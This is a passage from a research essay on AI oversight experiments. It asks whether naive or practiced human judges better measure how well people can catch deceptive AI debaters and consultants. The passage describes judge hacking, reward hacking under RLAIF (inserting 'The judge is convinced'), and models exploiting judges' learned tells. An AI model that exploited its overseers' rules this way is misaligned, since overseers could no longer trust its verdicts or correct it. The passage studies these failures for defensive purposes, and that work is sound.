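If practice can only help, naive judges' accuracy is the minimum to expect from future overseers. A developer who learns that unpracticed people reach 70% accuracy with some method could then plan on at least 70% from professionals. Michael and colleagues don't make this argument, but they expect further training to raise accuracy, which is the kind of assumption the argument needs.

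The case for naive judges requires that practice never lower a judge's accuracy against the future system. It isn't enough for practice to help against the systems judges practice on, because a judge who learns to spot a weakness in today's models may do worse than a beginner when a stronger model no longer has that weakness, or shows it while telling the truth.

Even when the condition holds, it covers only part of the distance between the experiment and the overseer. Let N stand for the accuracy of naive judges and P for the accuracy of practiced ones. A study measures N against a current system, and a developer wants to know P against a future one. The difference between them has two parts:

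P(future) − N(current) = [P(future) − N(future)] + [N(future) − N(current)]

The first bracket is the effect of practice against the future system, which the condition requires to be zero or more. The second is the effect of a stronger system on people with no practice, which could easily be negative. Suppose that naive judges are right 70% of the time today and would be right 58% of the time against a more persuasive system. If practice adds seven points, practiced overseers would be right 65% of the time. The experiment's 70% would then overstate their accuracy by five points, even though practice helped.

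The lower-bound argument justifies only the claim that practiced overseers would do at least as well as naive ones against the same system. It doesn't make naive judges' accuracy today a guaranteed minimum against stronger systems, though studies of practiced judges face the same uncertainty. It also doesn't bound the difference in accuracy between methods. If naive judges gain ten points from debate over consultancy, practiced judges could be more accurate with both and gain only three.

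A lower bound is useful only if it is reasonably high. On a question with two possible answers, guessing is right 50% of the time. The 57.6% in the main debate condition has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a cautious reader could put the bound slightly below 50%. The 70.1% from Rahman and colleagues would be more informative, but their judges were no longer naive after the first few sessions.

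A member of the public deciding which of two AI models to believe may have no more practice than the participants did. In that case, apart from the difference between systems, the accuracy of naive judges is the relevant measurement and doesn't need to be treated as a bound.

### Judges who are too weak for the task

The main objection to naive judges follows from Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold. If a judge can't follow either expert, a failure isn't evidence about the method. The natural test is to give judges a task far beyond them, and a group at New York University tried this with computer code.

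*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who couldn't program judged which of two possible outputs a short function would produce from a given input. AI models acted as the debaters and consultants, and judges could also use a search engine. Earlier experiments had given the experts an advantage by hiding a story from the judge. The group wanted a wider gap in knowledge, with experts who understood a whole field that the judge did not.

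All five judges were new to code, but they were practiced at judging because they had worked on the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues.

| Pilot | Questions | AI model | Correct in debate | Correct in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Easier programming problems (HumanEval) | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Harder, interview-level problems (APPS) | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

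The judges did well because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", so the correct output for "Hello world" was 0. A consultant defending 1 told the judge that the function used abstract and metaphorical logic. In another session, a debater said that even numbers were more likely to be palindromes and then called its own claim incorrect. Some judges also worked out an answer for themselves, so the easier questions weren't completely beyond them.

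Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions suggested misleading anyone, so the group had to remove that language. It sometimes switched sides on easy questions and argued for the correct answer. The model defending the correct answer made many more mistakes on hard questions. The group tried giving the models a step-by-step record of the program running, with a falsified version for the side defending the wrong answer, but this made little difference.

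In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, but only about 66% when the consultant argued for it. This is the opposite of what researchers need to study deception, though it may be due to chance, since the overall average implies that only two of the ten consultants defended a wrong answer.

The group dropped the project in that form because it couldn't get competent arguments for wrong answers on easy questions, and models on both sides made too many errors on hard ones. According to the postmortem, this was not a negative result for debate. The experiment was valid only if dishonest consultants could fool people, and the high accuracy in consultancy suggested that they couldn't. Each pilot had only ten sessions per method, so the small advantage of consultancy over debate means very little.

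Defenders of naive judges can point out that the pilots failed because the models lied poorly, which more practice at judging wouldn't have fixed. The judges were right in 35 of 40 sessions. An oversight study is also supposed to reproduce the overseers' lack of expertise. If researchers respond to every poor result by finding stronger judges, they may end up testing people who don't need the method.

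The defenders can also argue that the objection applies only when a method fails to help. If unpracticed judges do no better with a method, the cause could be the judges, the arguments or the rules, so it is unclear why short debates didn't help in the early experiments by Parrish and colleagues. But if unpracticed judges clearly improve, they can't have been too weak for the task. Researchers can also check whether judges are too weak by comparing their accuracy before and after the session, and choose easier questions if nobody improves under any method. Carro and colleagues did something similar by choosing questions with unfamiliar content but a simple structure, although they acknowledge that this makes it harder to generalise to complex work.

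That leaves the tasks where people would most need help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports experiments on code and logic in which AI models judged stronger models. Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings, on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and made almost no difference in the other two. An important factor was whether the judge checked a criticism or took the critic's word for it. The non-programmers in New York could check very little. They averaged between one and two and a half searches per session, and some searched for a single variable name because they couldn't tell it from a term in the programming language. A reader of the postmortem asked why they hadn't asked both models what to search for. A judge might think of that after a few sessions, or a researcher could put it in the instructions for first-time judges.

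## Whether skill gained on today's systems carries over to stronger ones

People who favour practiced judges have to believe that most of what a judge learns from today's AI systems will still help against stronger ones. Those who favour naive judges can doubt this while accepting that practice raises accuracy today. This is their main disagreement, and experiments could settle much of it.

### Two kinds of skill

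Practice can give a judge transferable skill, which would still help against a stronger system, and system-specific skill, which depends on the habits of the systems used in practice. In the compass debate, noticing that the ship's mate had only repeated what Marta said probably takes transferable skill, because second-hand evidence is weak no matter who presents it. A judge might also learn that a particular model writes shorter answers when it is defending something false. That rule could work very well, but it would stop working if the developer released a model that writes at the same length either way.

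The numbers in the following example are purely illustrative. Suppose that a naive judge is right 70% of the time, and that practice adds five points of transferable skill. Suppose also that 40% of today's sessions contain a tell, and that a practiced judge who spots it is right 95% of the time. The practiced judge's accuracy today is then

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 83%

If a stronger system has no tells, only the transferable skill is left, and the practiced judge is right 75% of the time. But a stronger system might also exploit the rule that the judge has learned. If it does so in 20% of sessions, and the judge is right only 20% of the time in those sessions, overall accuracy is

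0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 64%

| System | Naive judge | Practiced judge |
|---|---|---|
| Today's system, with a tell in 40% of sessions | 70% | 83% |
| Stronger system with no tells | 70% | 75% |
| Stronger system that exploits the learned rule in 20% of sessions | 70% | 64% |

An experiment on today's system would show that practice adds 13 points, but not that eight of them come from the tell. A judge whose 13 points all came from transferable skill would score the same today and keep that score against the stronger system. In this example, practiced judges do worse than naive ones once the system exploits the rule in more than about 9% of sessions.

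The example holds the naive judge's accuracy at 70% to isolate the effect of practice, but a stronger system would probably lower everyone's accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested oversight in four games, including debate, and found that it succeeded less often in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger.

### The tells that judges found in GPT-4

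Michael and colleagues published the advice from their feedback sessions in New York, and some of it is clearly system-specific. One tip for GPT-4 was to ask about the other answer, because AI experts "often give themselves away". Another was to ask for a summary of the whole story, because the developer's training might lead a model to reveal the right answer even while arguing for the wrong one. Judges also learned to distrust arguments with few quotations, or with quotations that had little to do with the surrounding claims. One suggestion was to write to the model as one would to ChatGPT and threaten to vote against it unless it replied only with quotations.

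The results fit this advice. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant was dishonest and 74% of the time when it was honest. With human consultants, judges did better when the consultant was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie clearly shows the judge that the consultant is dishonest, while a judge who catches no lie may still wonder whether an honest consultant is hiding something.

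The 13-point difference could be due to chance. If the 76 sessions were split about evenly between honest and dishonest consultants, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.15. Even if the difference is real, it shows only that GPT-4 lied unconvincingly, and a beginner might have caught many of the same lies.

Michael and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much judges varied in each condition, and found by far the most variation with AI consultants. If the estimates are accurate, a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 52% of the time with an AI consultant, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97% of the time. With human consultants, the figures are about 60% and 86%. We'd expect this pattern if some judges had learned GPT-4's tells and others hadn't. But each judge had only a handful of AI consultancies, so the estimates are very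 uncertain.

The same study shows how such a rule can fail against a better liar. Asking for evidence for the other answer often exposed GPT-4, but the advice for human consultancies was that it "might not work". Dishonest human consultants, who were more skilled deceivers than GPT-4 in this experiment, had learned to reply that the story contained no such evidence.

A rule like this can also mislead a judge. Suppose a judge has learned that dishonest consultants stumble when asked about the other answer. GPT-4, defending the claim that Marta thought the compass was faulty, might stumble by mentioning the letter warning her about the police. A stronger model could reply smoothly that the police appear only in a minor subplot. A judge who takes a smooth reply as a sign of honesty would trust the dishonest model more than a beginner would.

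Something similar may have happened in the debates between humans. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had relied on superficial behaviour in about three (13%) of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

### Habits that could carry over

Asking for the text around a quotation is a better candidate for a transferable skill, and it appears in the advice for both human and AI experts. It works because it brings out more evidence, whatever the expert's habits. The judges also recommended asking for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, even ones chosen at random, and then asking the consultant to explain them, which might force a dishonest consultant to contradict an earlier claim.

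In one published debate, the judge used this method to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story called *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the other that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge repeatedly asked the second debater for the full passage around the arms sale. The text the debater supplied showed Pashkov pocketing an invoice in the Cubans' room, which fitted the first debater's evidence that he later planted their invoice in a stolen car. The judge put 99% on the scapegoat answer, which was correct.

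One of the judge's stated reasons was that the first debater's evidence came later in the story and the second debater had not contested it, which is a sensible way to weigh evidence in any dispute. Another was a feeling that this was the story's "end twist". That feeling draws on knowledge of a type of question, which is not specific to an AI system but does not transfer usefully either. The scoring rewarded judges for choosing the answer the question writer had marked as correct, so it helped to know how such writers think. A good feel for the endings of old science fiction stories may give a judge no advantage in checking an AI system's research.

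Even if the habit of asking for the surrounding text carries over to a stronger system, it could help less than it did before. The system might choose passages whose surrounding text doesn't hurt its case. Human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and a system with a whole library to quote from could reveal a far smaller share.

Other habits may become more useful as systems improve, such as treating a debater's failure to answer a claim as evidence that the claim is true. This inference works only if the debater could have refuted the claim had it been false. The judges in New York rated AI debaters at 1.6 on a five-point scale for responding to their opponents' arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. A judge who practiced only on GPT-4 might reasonably learn to ignore silence. Michael and colleagues expect judges to be able to rely on it more as debaters get better,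 so that judge would need to unlearn the habit.

An important exception is what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments, which they encountered in 2020 while running debates, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could give a long argument that both sides knew was incorrect, but neither side could say with confidence which step was wrong. A judge who had learned to trust unanswered claims would be misled. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem with their short stories, so their judges would have had little chance to learn about it.

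Training judges to look for contradictions may help more than teaching them about biases. Liu and colleagues studied debates in which one side tried to exploit a cognitive bias. Among judges who based their decision on inconsistencies, 2 of 8 sided with the biased debater, compared with 119 of 188 among the others. Judges who pointed out a flaw in the reasoning also did so less often (9 of 19). But judges who alluded to the bias itself sided with the biased debater about as often (8 of 13) as those who noticed nothing. These groups are very small, though, and all of the judges were close to beginners, so we don't know whether practice would teach other people to look for contradictions.

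Checking claims is another habit that might carry over. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in the two pairings of AI models where debate didn't help with code and logic, the judges' rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points when a critic was added. The critic in those pairings was also no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, so the experiments can't show how much the drop in checking mattered by itself. If people behave the same way, practice would need to teach them to keep checking even when a confident expert seems to have done it for them.

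### From easy questions to hard ones

Khan and colleagues designed their training with a similar transfer problem in mind. They wanted methods that could be learned on easy questions with known answers and then used on hard questions without them. For one week, 30 paid annotators answered 24 easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate*, six under each of four protocols, and saw the correct answer after each one. The main study used hard questions about science fiction stories, and the judges never saw the correct answers.

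In a second week, the annotators answered 24 of the hard questions without feedback. Khan and colleagues removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other annotators and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality, which left 21. When they later ranked the annotators by accuracy, the order was much the same as for agreement. This is encouraging for selecting overseers without an answer key. But agreement would be a poor guide if a stronger system had found an argument that fools most people, because the few who resisted it would look like the worst judges.

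In the main study, each judge answered 47 questions over four weeks. Judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. The experts were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, released in 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how well people can oversee AI.

These judges had done far more than 48 practice questions by then. Between the selection phase and the main study, they made 2,362 judgments in seven smaller experiments, or about 112 per judge. They had practiced a lot but had seen correct answers for only 24 easy questions. A professional overseer's position is likely to be closer to theirs than to that of the judges in New York, who learned the answer every time.

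The appendices don't show whether the judges improved. Accuracy in debates that judges only read stayed between 86% and 92% from the first of these experiments to the main study. Meanwhile, the researchers changed the debaters' model, their instructions and the length of their arguments, and every experiment used different questions. The judges might have improved while the questions got harder, or they might not have changed. Still, accuracy did not collapse as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

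There was also no untrained group. The nearest comparison is the no-assistance baseline, in which judges were right 60% of the time. That baseline can be used to measure how much the arguments helped, but not the effect of practice.

In a later experiment, the judges faced weaker systems than before. Khan and colleagues rated AI debaters on the Elo scale, which is used to compare chess players, according to how often they persuaded AI judges. The main debater was rated 141. The weaker ones, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, were rated 79 and −60, so the main debater should beat them about 59% and 76% of the time. The human judges were less accurate in debates between copies of these weaker models, which suggests that a judge's accuracy in debate depends heavily on how well the honest side argues. However, the experiment went from strong systems to weak ones, and it again included no unpracticed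 judges for comparison.

The judges' errors also suggest a limit to what practice can do. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More than a hundred sessions had not solved this problem, and a stronger consultant would presumably hide evidence better. In debate, wrong verdicts most often occurred because the honest side used evidence poorly (67%), which a judge can do little about.

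Knowing when to be confident may be an especially hard skill to carry over to stronger systems. Khan and colleagues first gave judges a score that rewarded accurate confidence ratings, but many judges wrongly concluded that they should always be as confident as possible, so the researchers replaced the score with a calibration game that took one to two hours. In the main study, when judges only read the debate, setting aside ratings below 75% left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. An overseer could use a cutoff like this to decide which cases need more work, but the cutoff is right only for the systems it was measured on. If a stronger system makes false answers feel as convincing as true ones, a judge who feels 90% sure might be right only 70% of the time and could not notice this without feedback.

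### Systems that persuade better than people

AI systems have become much more persuasive since these experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In 2023, the university debaters in the New York experiment could stand in for AI systems stronger than GPT-4, because they were better than GPT-4 at arguing and deceiving. Judges trained on human debaters today might be practicing against opponents weaker than current AI systems. Tells typical of human liars might be useless against those systems.

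The persuasion results don't show that judges will fail, because persuading someone to donate money is different from defending a false answer while an equally capable opponent points out its flaws. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive raised the accuracy of AI judges, because the models became relatively better at arguing for correct answers, whereas making consultants more persuasive lowered it. The value of practice against a stronger system may therefore depend on whether the judge faces that system alone.

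### Judge hacking

A system might stop showing a tell because it has become more capable. Training might also teach it to exploit the judge's errors, which is more worrying. Researchers call this judge hacking, a term Carro and colleagues trace to Voudouris and colleagues (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

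Random errors are harder for a debater to exploit than systematic ones. A debater can't do much to benefit from a judge's occasional distraction, but can learn to write long answers if the judge always distrusts short ones. Practice probably reduces random errors, but it can also create systematic ones, because a judge applies a learned rule the same way every time.

Practicing together might make this worse. One purpose of the feedback sessions in New York was to help participants settle on shared norms. If everyone learns the same rule, a system that exploits it can fool the whole group. In the illustrative example, each practiced judge was right 20% of the time in the sessions where the system exploited the rule. If three such judges voted independently, their majority would be right only about 10% of the time, compared with about 78% for three naive judges who were each right 70% of the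 time. A group would be safer if its members had practiced on different systems, or if some had not practiced at all.

Experiments have now shown judge hacking in systems trained against AI judges. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI model to judge debates about mathematical problems. Training raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

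Kenton and colleagues studied the problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. A model called Alice gives an answer. In some versions, a second model called Bob responds, and in the longest version Alice then rebuts Bob. When Alice was the only speaker and the judge was weakened, training led Alice to use impersonation and insert comments such as "The judge is convinced". Carro and colleagues describe the work as the first evidence that training with debate reduces such behaviour compared with standard RLAIF.

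The comparison between the standard and weakened AI judges is especially relevant to practice. With one response from Bob, the weakened judge held up much less well than the standard judge. Adding Alice's rebuttal nearly closed the gap in accuracy. But the weakened judge's verdicts still started out less reliable and declined during training at about the same rate as the standard judge's without the rebuttal. If practice did for people what greater strength did for these judges, it might raise their initial accuracy without slowing the later decline. This is only an analogy, since people may notice that something has changed and adapt in ways these judges could not.

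Naive judges also make systematic errors, as the 119 of 188 judges who sided with the biased debater show, and an AI system could learn to exploit those too. Judge hacking is therefore not, by itself, an argument for using naive judges. Practice would be worthwhile if it removed more exploitable errors than it added, but none of the studies described here measured both.

### Copying practiced judges into an AI judge

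The risk grows if a developer uses practiced people to train an AI judge and then trains AI debaters against it, as Michael and colleagues propose. The AI judge would learn whatever predicts the people's verdicts. If the people distrust arguments with few quotations, the AI judge will probably learn to do the same, even if nobody mentions the rule.

Training then puts much more pressure on that rule than a human judge would ever face, because the debaters take part in a huge number of debates. Debaters that use more quotations win more often, so training makes them quote more whether their answer is true or false. Eventually the number of quotations no longer indicates honesty, but the AI judge still rewards it. A person might become suspicious after the hundredth irrelevant quotation, whereas the AI judge has only the old verdicts to rely on until someone retrains it.

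Training the AI judge on correct answers instead of human verdicts wouldn't necessarily help. If dishonest debaters in the training data did use fewer quotations, the judge would still learn to treat fewer quotations as a sign of dishonesty, possibly more thoroughly. The problem comes from the weak debaters in the data as much as from the people who judged them. Michael and colleagues warn against artificially weakening dishonest debaters, for example by using only models already trained to be helpful and honest. Effective lies might then appear only in much more capable systems, before honest debaters have learned to answer them.

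An early attempt to train an AI judge also suggests that good reasoning may be harder to copy than verdicts. When Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates in New York, its accuracy as a judge improved if it learned to predict only the correct answer, but fell if it also learned to imitate human reasoning. A more capable model might do better, but the result raises the possibility that an AI judge could learn people's shortcuts without learning when to ignore them.

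AI judges can add weaknesses of their own. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges at first believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones and preferred longer arguments. The researchers dealt with these problems by rewriting the instructions and limiting the length of arguments. They could do this because they knew the correct answers and so could see when the judge went wrong.

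Michael and colleagues want people to keep correcting the AI judge and to look for ways to make both it and the debaters fail. This would help only if those people can see when an old rule has stopped working. If they learned the rule from the same early systems as the AI judge, they may confirm its mistakes. Using only naive people would avoid that problem, but the AI judge would then copy beginners' errors. A developer could use both practiced and naive people and investigate the debates on which the two groups disagree.

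### An experiment to measure what carries over

The most direct test would have people practice on a weaker system and then judge a stronger one. Researchers would recruit people with no experience and randomly assign half to practice. The practice group might do 20 sessions with the weaker system and learn the correct answer after each one. Everyone would then judge some new questions with the weaker system and others with the stronger one, without feedback.

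Random assignment ensures that the practiced judges weren't already better at judging. Withholding feedback during the test keeps them from learning the stronger system's telltale signs as they go, something an overseer of a superhuman system may be unable to do.

The test would produce four accuracy figures. If P and N stand for the accuracy of practiced and naive judges, the share of the benefit that carries over is

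[P(stronger) − N(stronger)] / [P(weaker) − N(weaker)]

In the illustrative example, practice adds 13 points with the weaker system. If it adds five points with the stronger one, the share is about 38%. If the stronger system exploits the rule that practiced judges learned, and they score six points below naive judges, the share is about −46%. A share near 100% would strongly support using practiced judges as stand-ins for professional overseers, while one near zero would mean practice had taught them little beyond how one system behaves. The calculation only makes sense if practice clearly helps with the weaker system, since otherwise there is no benefit to carry over.

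The researchers would also have to confirm that the stronger system is better at defending false answers, not just at answering questions. They could check whether its dishonest consultants fool naive judges more often than the weaker system's do. They need to confirm this because, in the pilots with computer code, more capable models sometimes refused to mislead anyone or switched to the correct side.

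To detect a difference between 75% and 70% with the stronger system, the experiment would need about 1,250 independent verdicts in each group. Each naive judge should give only one verdict, so that group would need 1,250 people. Practiced judges could give ten each, and about 240 of them would be enough if verdicts from the same person had a correlation of 0.1. Training them would take 4,800 sessions, which is more than eleven times the size of the whole New York experiment. But Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments by using AI experts, so an experiment this large is feasible.

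Two additions would make the test more informative. One group could practice on several systems, which might keep its members from relying on telltale signs specific to one. Researchers could also train the stronger system against an AI judge that imitates the practiced group. This would show how much harm the group's learned rules can do once a system has had the chance to exploit them, whereas the test without this training would mostly show whether the rules stop working when a system improves.

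A single experiment would cover only one step up in capability, and only on questions whose answers the researchers know. Repeating it with increasingly large gaps between the practice system and the test system would show whether the share of skill that carries over stays steady or shrinks. Developers would need that trend to estimate how a trained overseer would do against a system stronger than any researchers can test.

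## What other fields found when they compared novices with professionals

Psychologists have found that experience greatly improves judgment in some professions and hardly at all in others. The reasons for this difference help predict whether practice would make an overseer better.

### When experience turns into skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment has to contain cues that regularly go with particular outcomes, and people need a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached this agreement after starting their joint study expecting to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive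 judgments go wrong.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care get quick feedback and work with cues that predict outcomes. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A stock trader also gets quick feedback but can learn little from it, because the current price already reflects any public information that would predict future prices.

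Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether their experienced members performed well. Accountants, livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe that most professions have it.

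### Which parts of an overseer's job meet the conditions

An overseer's skill would probably be uneven in a similar way. Checking a quotation against its source meets both conditions, because the words either match or they don't, and the overseer finds out at once. So does checking a calculation or a single step in a proof. A developer could train people on these tasks by planting errors and then showing them which ones they missed.

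Judging whether a quotation fairly represents the whole text is harder than checking that it is accurate. In the compass debate, an overseer could confirm in seconds that the ship's mate called the needle faulty, and still not know that the mate had never looked at the needle. People can practice this judgment on texts that somebody else has read in full, but a stronger system may choose its quotations differently. Similarly, Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who gained their experience on other kinds of fire and then face one in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports.

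Deciding whether a system is hiding something may meet neither condition. The system may give no reliable sign of it, and the overseer may not learn the truth for years.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for situations that teach people the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Something similar could happen when a system trained on an overseer's verdicts learns to exploit one of the overseer's rules. The overseer would approve more of its answers, and the rising approval rate would look like evidence that the system was becoming more honest.

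Overseers couldn't rely on their own confidence as a sign that they were right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as strongly as before that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on how good it is. A persuasive AI system could presumably make a very coherent case for a false answer.

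These conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. An overseer with enough time can work through an argument step by step. But nobody can check every step of a very long argument, and intuition would influence which steps the overseer chose to check.

Chess offers a more encouraging example. Players such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find, but those grandmasters could recognise that an idea was sound when someone led them through it. This supports the hope in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that judges can follow arguments they could never have produced. However, even the weaker players here were grandmasters, and the person explaining the move wasn't trying to make a bad one look good.

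Kahneman and Klein also describe an experiment that bears on AI judges trained to copy people. In 1970, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test. He built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test's 11 scales, then compared the two on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people are inconsistent and a model applies the same weights every time. An AI judge might therefore outperform the practiced people whose verdicts it learned from. But a copy also keeps their systematic errors, and Goldberg's models did not have to judge patients who had been trained to fool them.

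### Police officers and students as lie detectors

Lie detection resembles oversight more closely than medicine or chess does, because the person being judged may be trying to mislead the judge. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. People correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

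Most of the judges were students, but 2,842 were police officers, court judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers, auditors and others whose work is supposed to give them experience with lies. In 19 studies, professionals and other people judged the same statements. The professionals did slightly worse, by 0.025 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.105 worse to 0.055 better. These results make even a small benefit from professional experience unlikely.

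Experience may have made the professionals more suspicious. Across all the studies, they believed 52% of statements, compared with 56% for everyone else, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when both groups judged the same statements. A suspicious judge catches more lies but also rejects more truths. The practiced judges in New York were right more often when an AI consultant was dishonest than when it was honest, and greater suspicion may partly explain this.

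This matters because in most lie-detection experiments, as in most studies of consultancy, half of the statements are false. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine what this even split implies. If an AI system made 1,000 statements and lied in ten of them, an average judge with the accuracy rates above would flag about five of the lies, along with about 386 of the 990 truths. Only about 1% of the flagged statements would be lies.

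The comparison is weak evidence about practice with good feedback. A detective who believes a liar may never find out, and Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which researchers trained the judges. The judges also had to decide on the spot, without gathering more evidence. When people are asked how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually describe physical evidence or information from someone else, which often took days or weeks to emerge. In a debate, an opponent can give the judge such evidence immediately, so these studies are a better guide to how well an overseer would judge one system's honesty from a general impression than to debate.

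Some of Bond and DePaulo's other results bear on system-specific skill. Judges who had already seen a person speak were right about that person 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who hadn't. Familiarity with a person therefore seems to help a little, but these experiments don't show whether it helps in judging anyone else. People also believed someone more readily when talking to that person than when watching the conversation. An overseer who questions an AI system directly might likewise become too trusting, although questioning can also bring out useful evidence.

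### Why the professionals did no better

People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes, or because liars give few signs. Practice could correct the first problem, but it can't do much about the second. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge something they can't observe directly. In its simplest form, which leaves out anything the measured cues don't capture, the model is

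r = G × E × S

where r is the correlation between a person's judgments and the truth. G measures how well the person's use of the cues matches the cues' real value, E how well the cues predict the truth, and S how consistently the person uses them.

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 0.95, E is 0.3 and S is 0.75. The correlation r is then about 0.21, close to the average that Bond and DePaulo found. Teaching the judge which cues to use would raise G to 1, but r would rise only to about 0.23. Doubling E, the strength of the cues, while G stayed at 0.95 would raise r to 0.43. If the cues carried no information, r would be zero however well trained the judge was.

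Hartwig and Bond found that when people describe how they detect lies, they often mention useless signs, especially eye contact. But eye contact has little influence on their actual judgments, which mostly follow cues that do go with lying. For instance, people are more likely to believe a detailed statement, and true statements tend to contain more detail. The main problem is that even the best cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond conclude that increasing the differences in behavior between liars and truth tellers would improve lie detection more than teaching people which cues to use.

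This is a reason to improve the oversight protocol before trying to improve the judge. A rule that forces a dishonest expert to answer an opponent or show the text around a quotation gives the judge stronger cues, which could also help a judge with no practice. The lens-model results concern behaviour, though, and the facts an opponent brings out in a debate could be much better evidence than behaviour.

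### Whether training helps lie detectors

Bond and DePaulo left out trained judges, so the best evidence on practice comes from a later meta-analysis, *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016), which combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained group. Training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average trained judge ahead of about 63% of untrained ones if scores follow a bell curve. The results varied widely, and published studies showed larger benefits than unpublished ones.

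| Type of training | Studies | Average benefit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Telling judges whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Teaching signs in behaviour or voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Teaching judges to assess what the person says | 7 | 0.65 |

Feedback on verdicts had the smallest effect, and most of that came from a single study. Without it, the benefit fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Hauch and colleagues suggest that these judges learned whether they had been right but not which cues to rely on. If so, seeing the correct answers may not be enough for a study to count someone as practiced. The judges in New York also met to discuss sessions that had gone wrong, which may have taught them more than the answers did.

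Training programmes of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect, while longer ones raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The 18-minute tutorial in the first study by Recchia and colleagues would fall into the shorter group, although it taught people to question an AI system rather than to detect lies.

Assessing what someone says seems the most promising skill for oversight, since an overseer will usually have only text. But some of the best cues may not carry over to language models. True accounts tend to be more detailed and more logically structured, and people telling the truth more often admit that they can't remember something. A model can easily write a false account with all these features. A judge who had learned these cues from human liars might therefore trust the model more than an untrained judge would.

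### Forecasters who learned the outcomes

Forecasting shows what selection and training can achieve when people eventually find out whether they were right. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events most accurately. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the approach of one group, the Good Judgment Project.

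The group found that three things improved accuracy. The first was training in probability, which taught people to average several estimates and to use reference classes. Someone predicting whether a ceasefire will hold, for example, would first ask how often similar ceasefires have held. The second was working in teams, where forecasters shared information and discussed their reasons. The third was tracking, which put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams.

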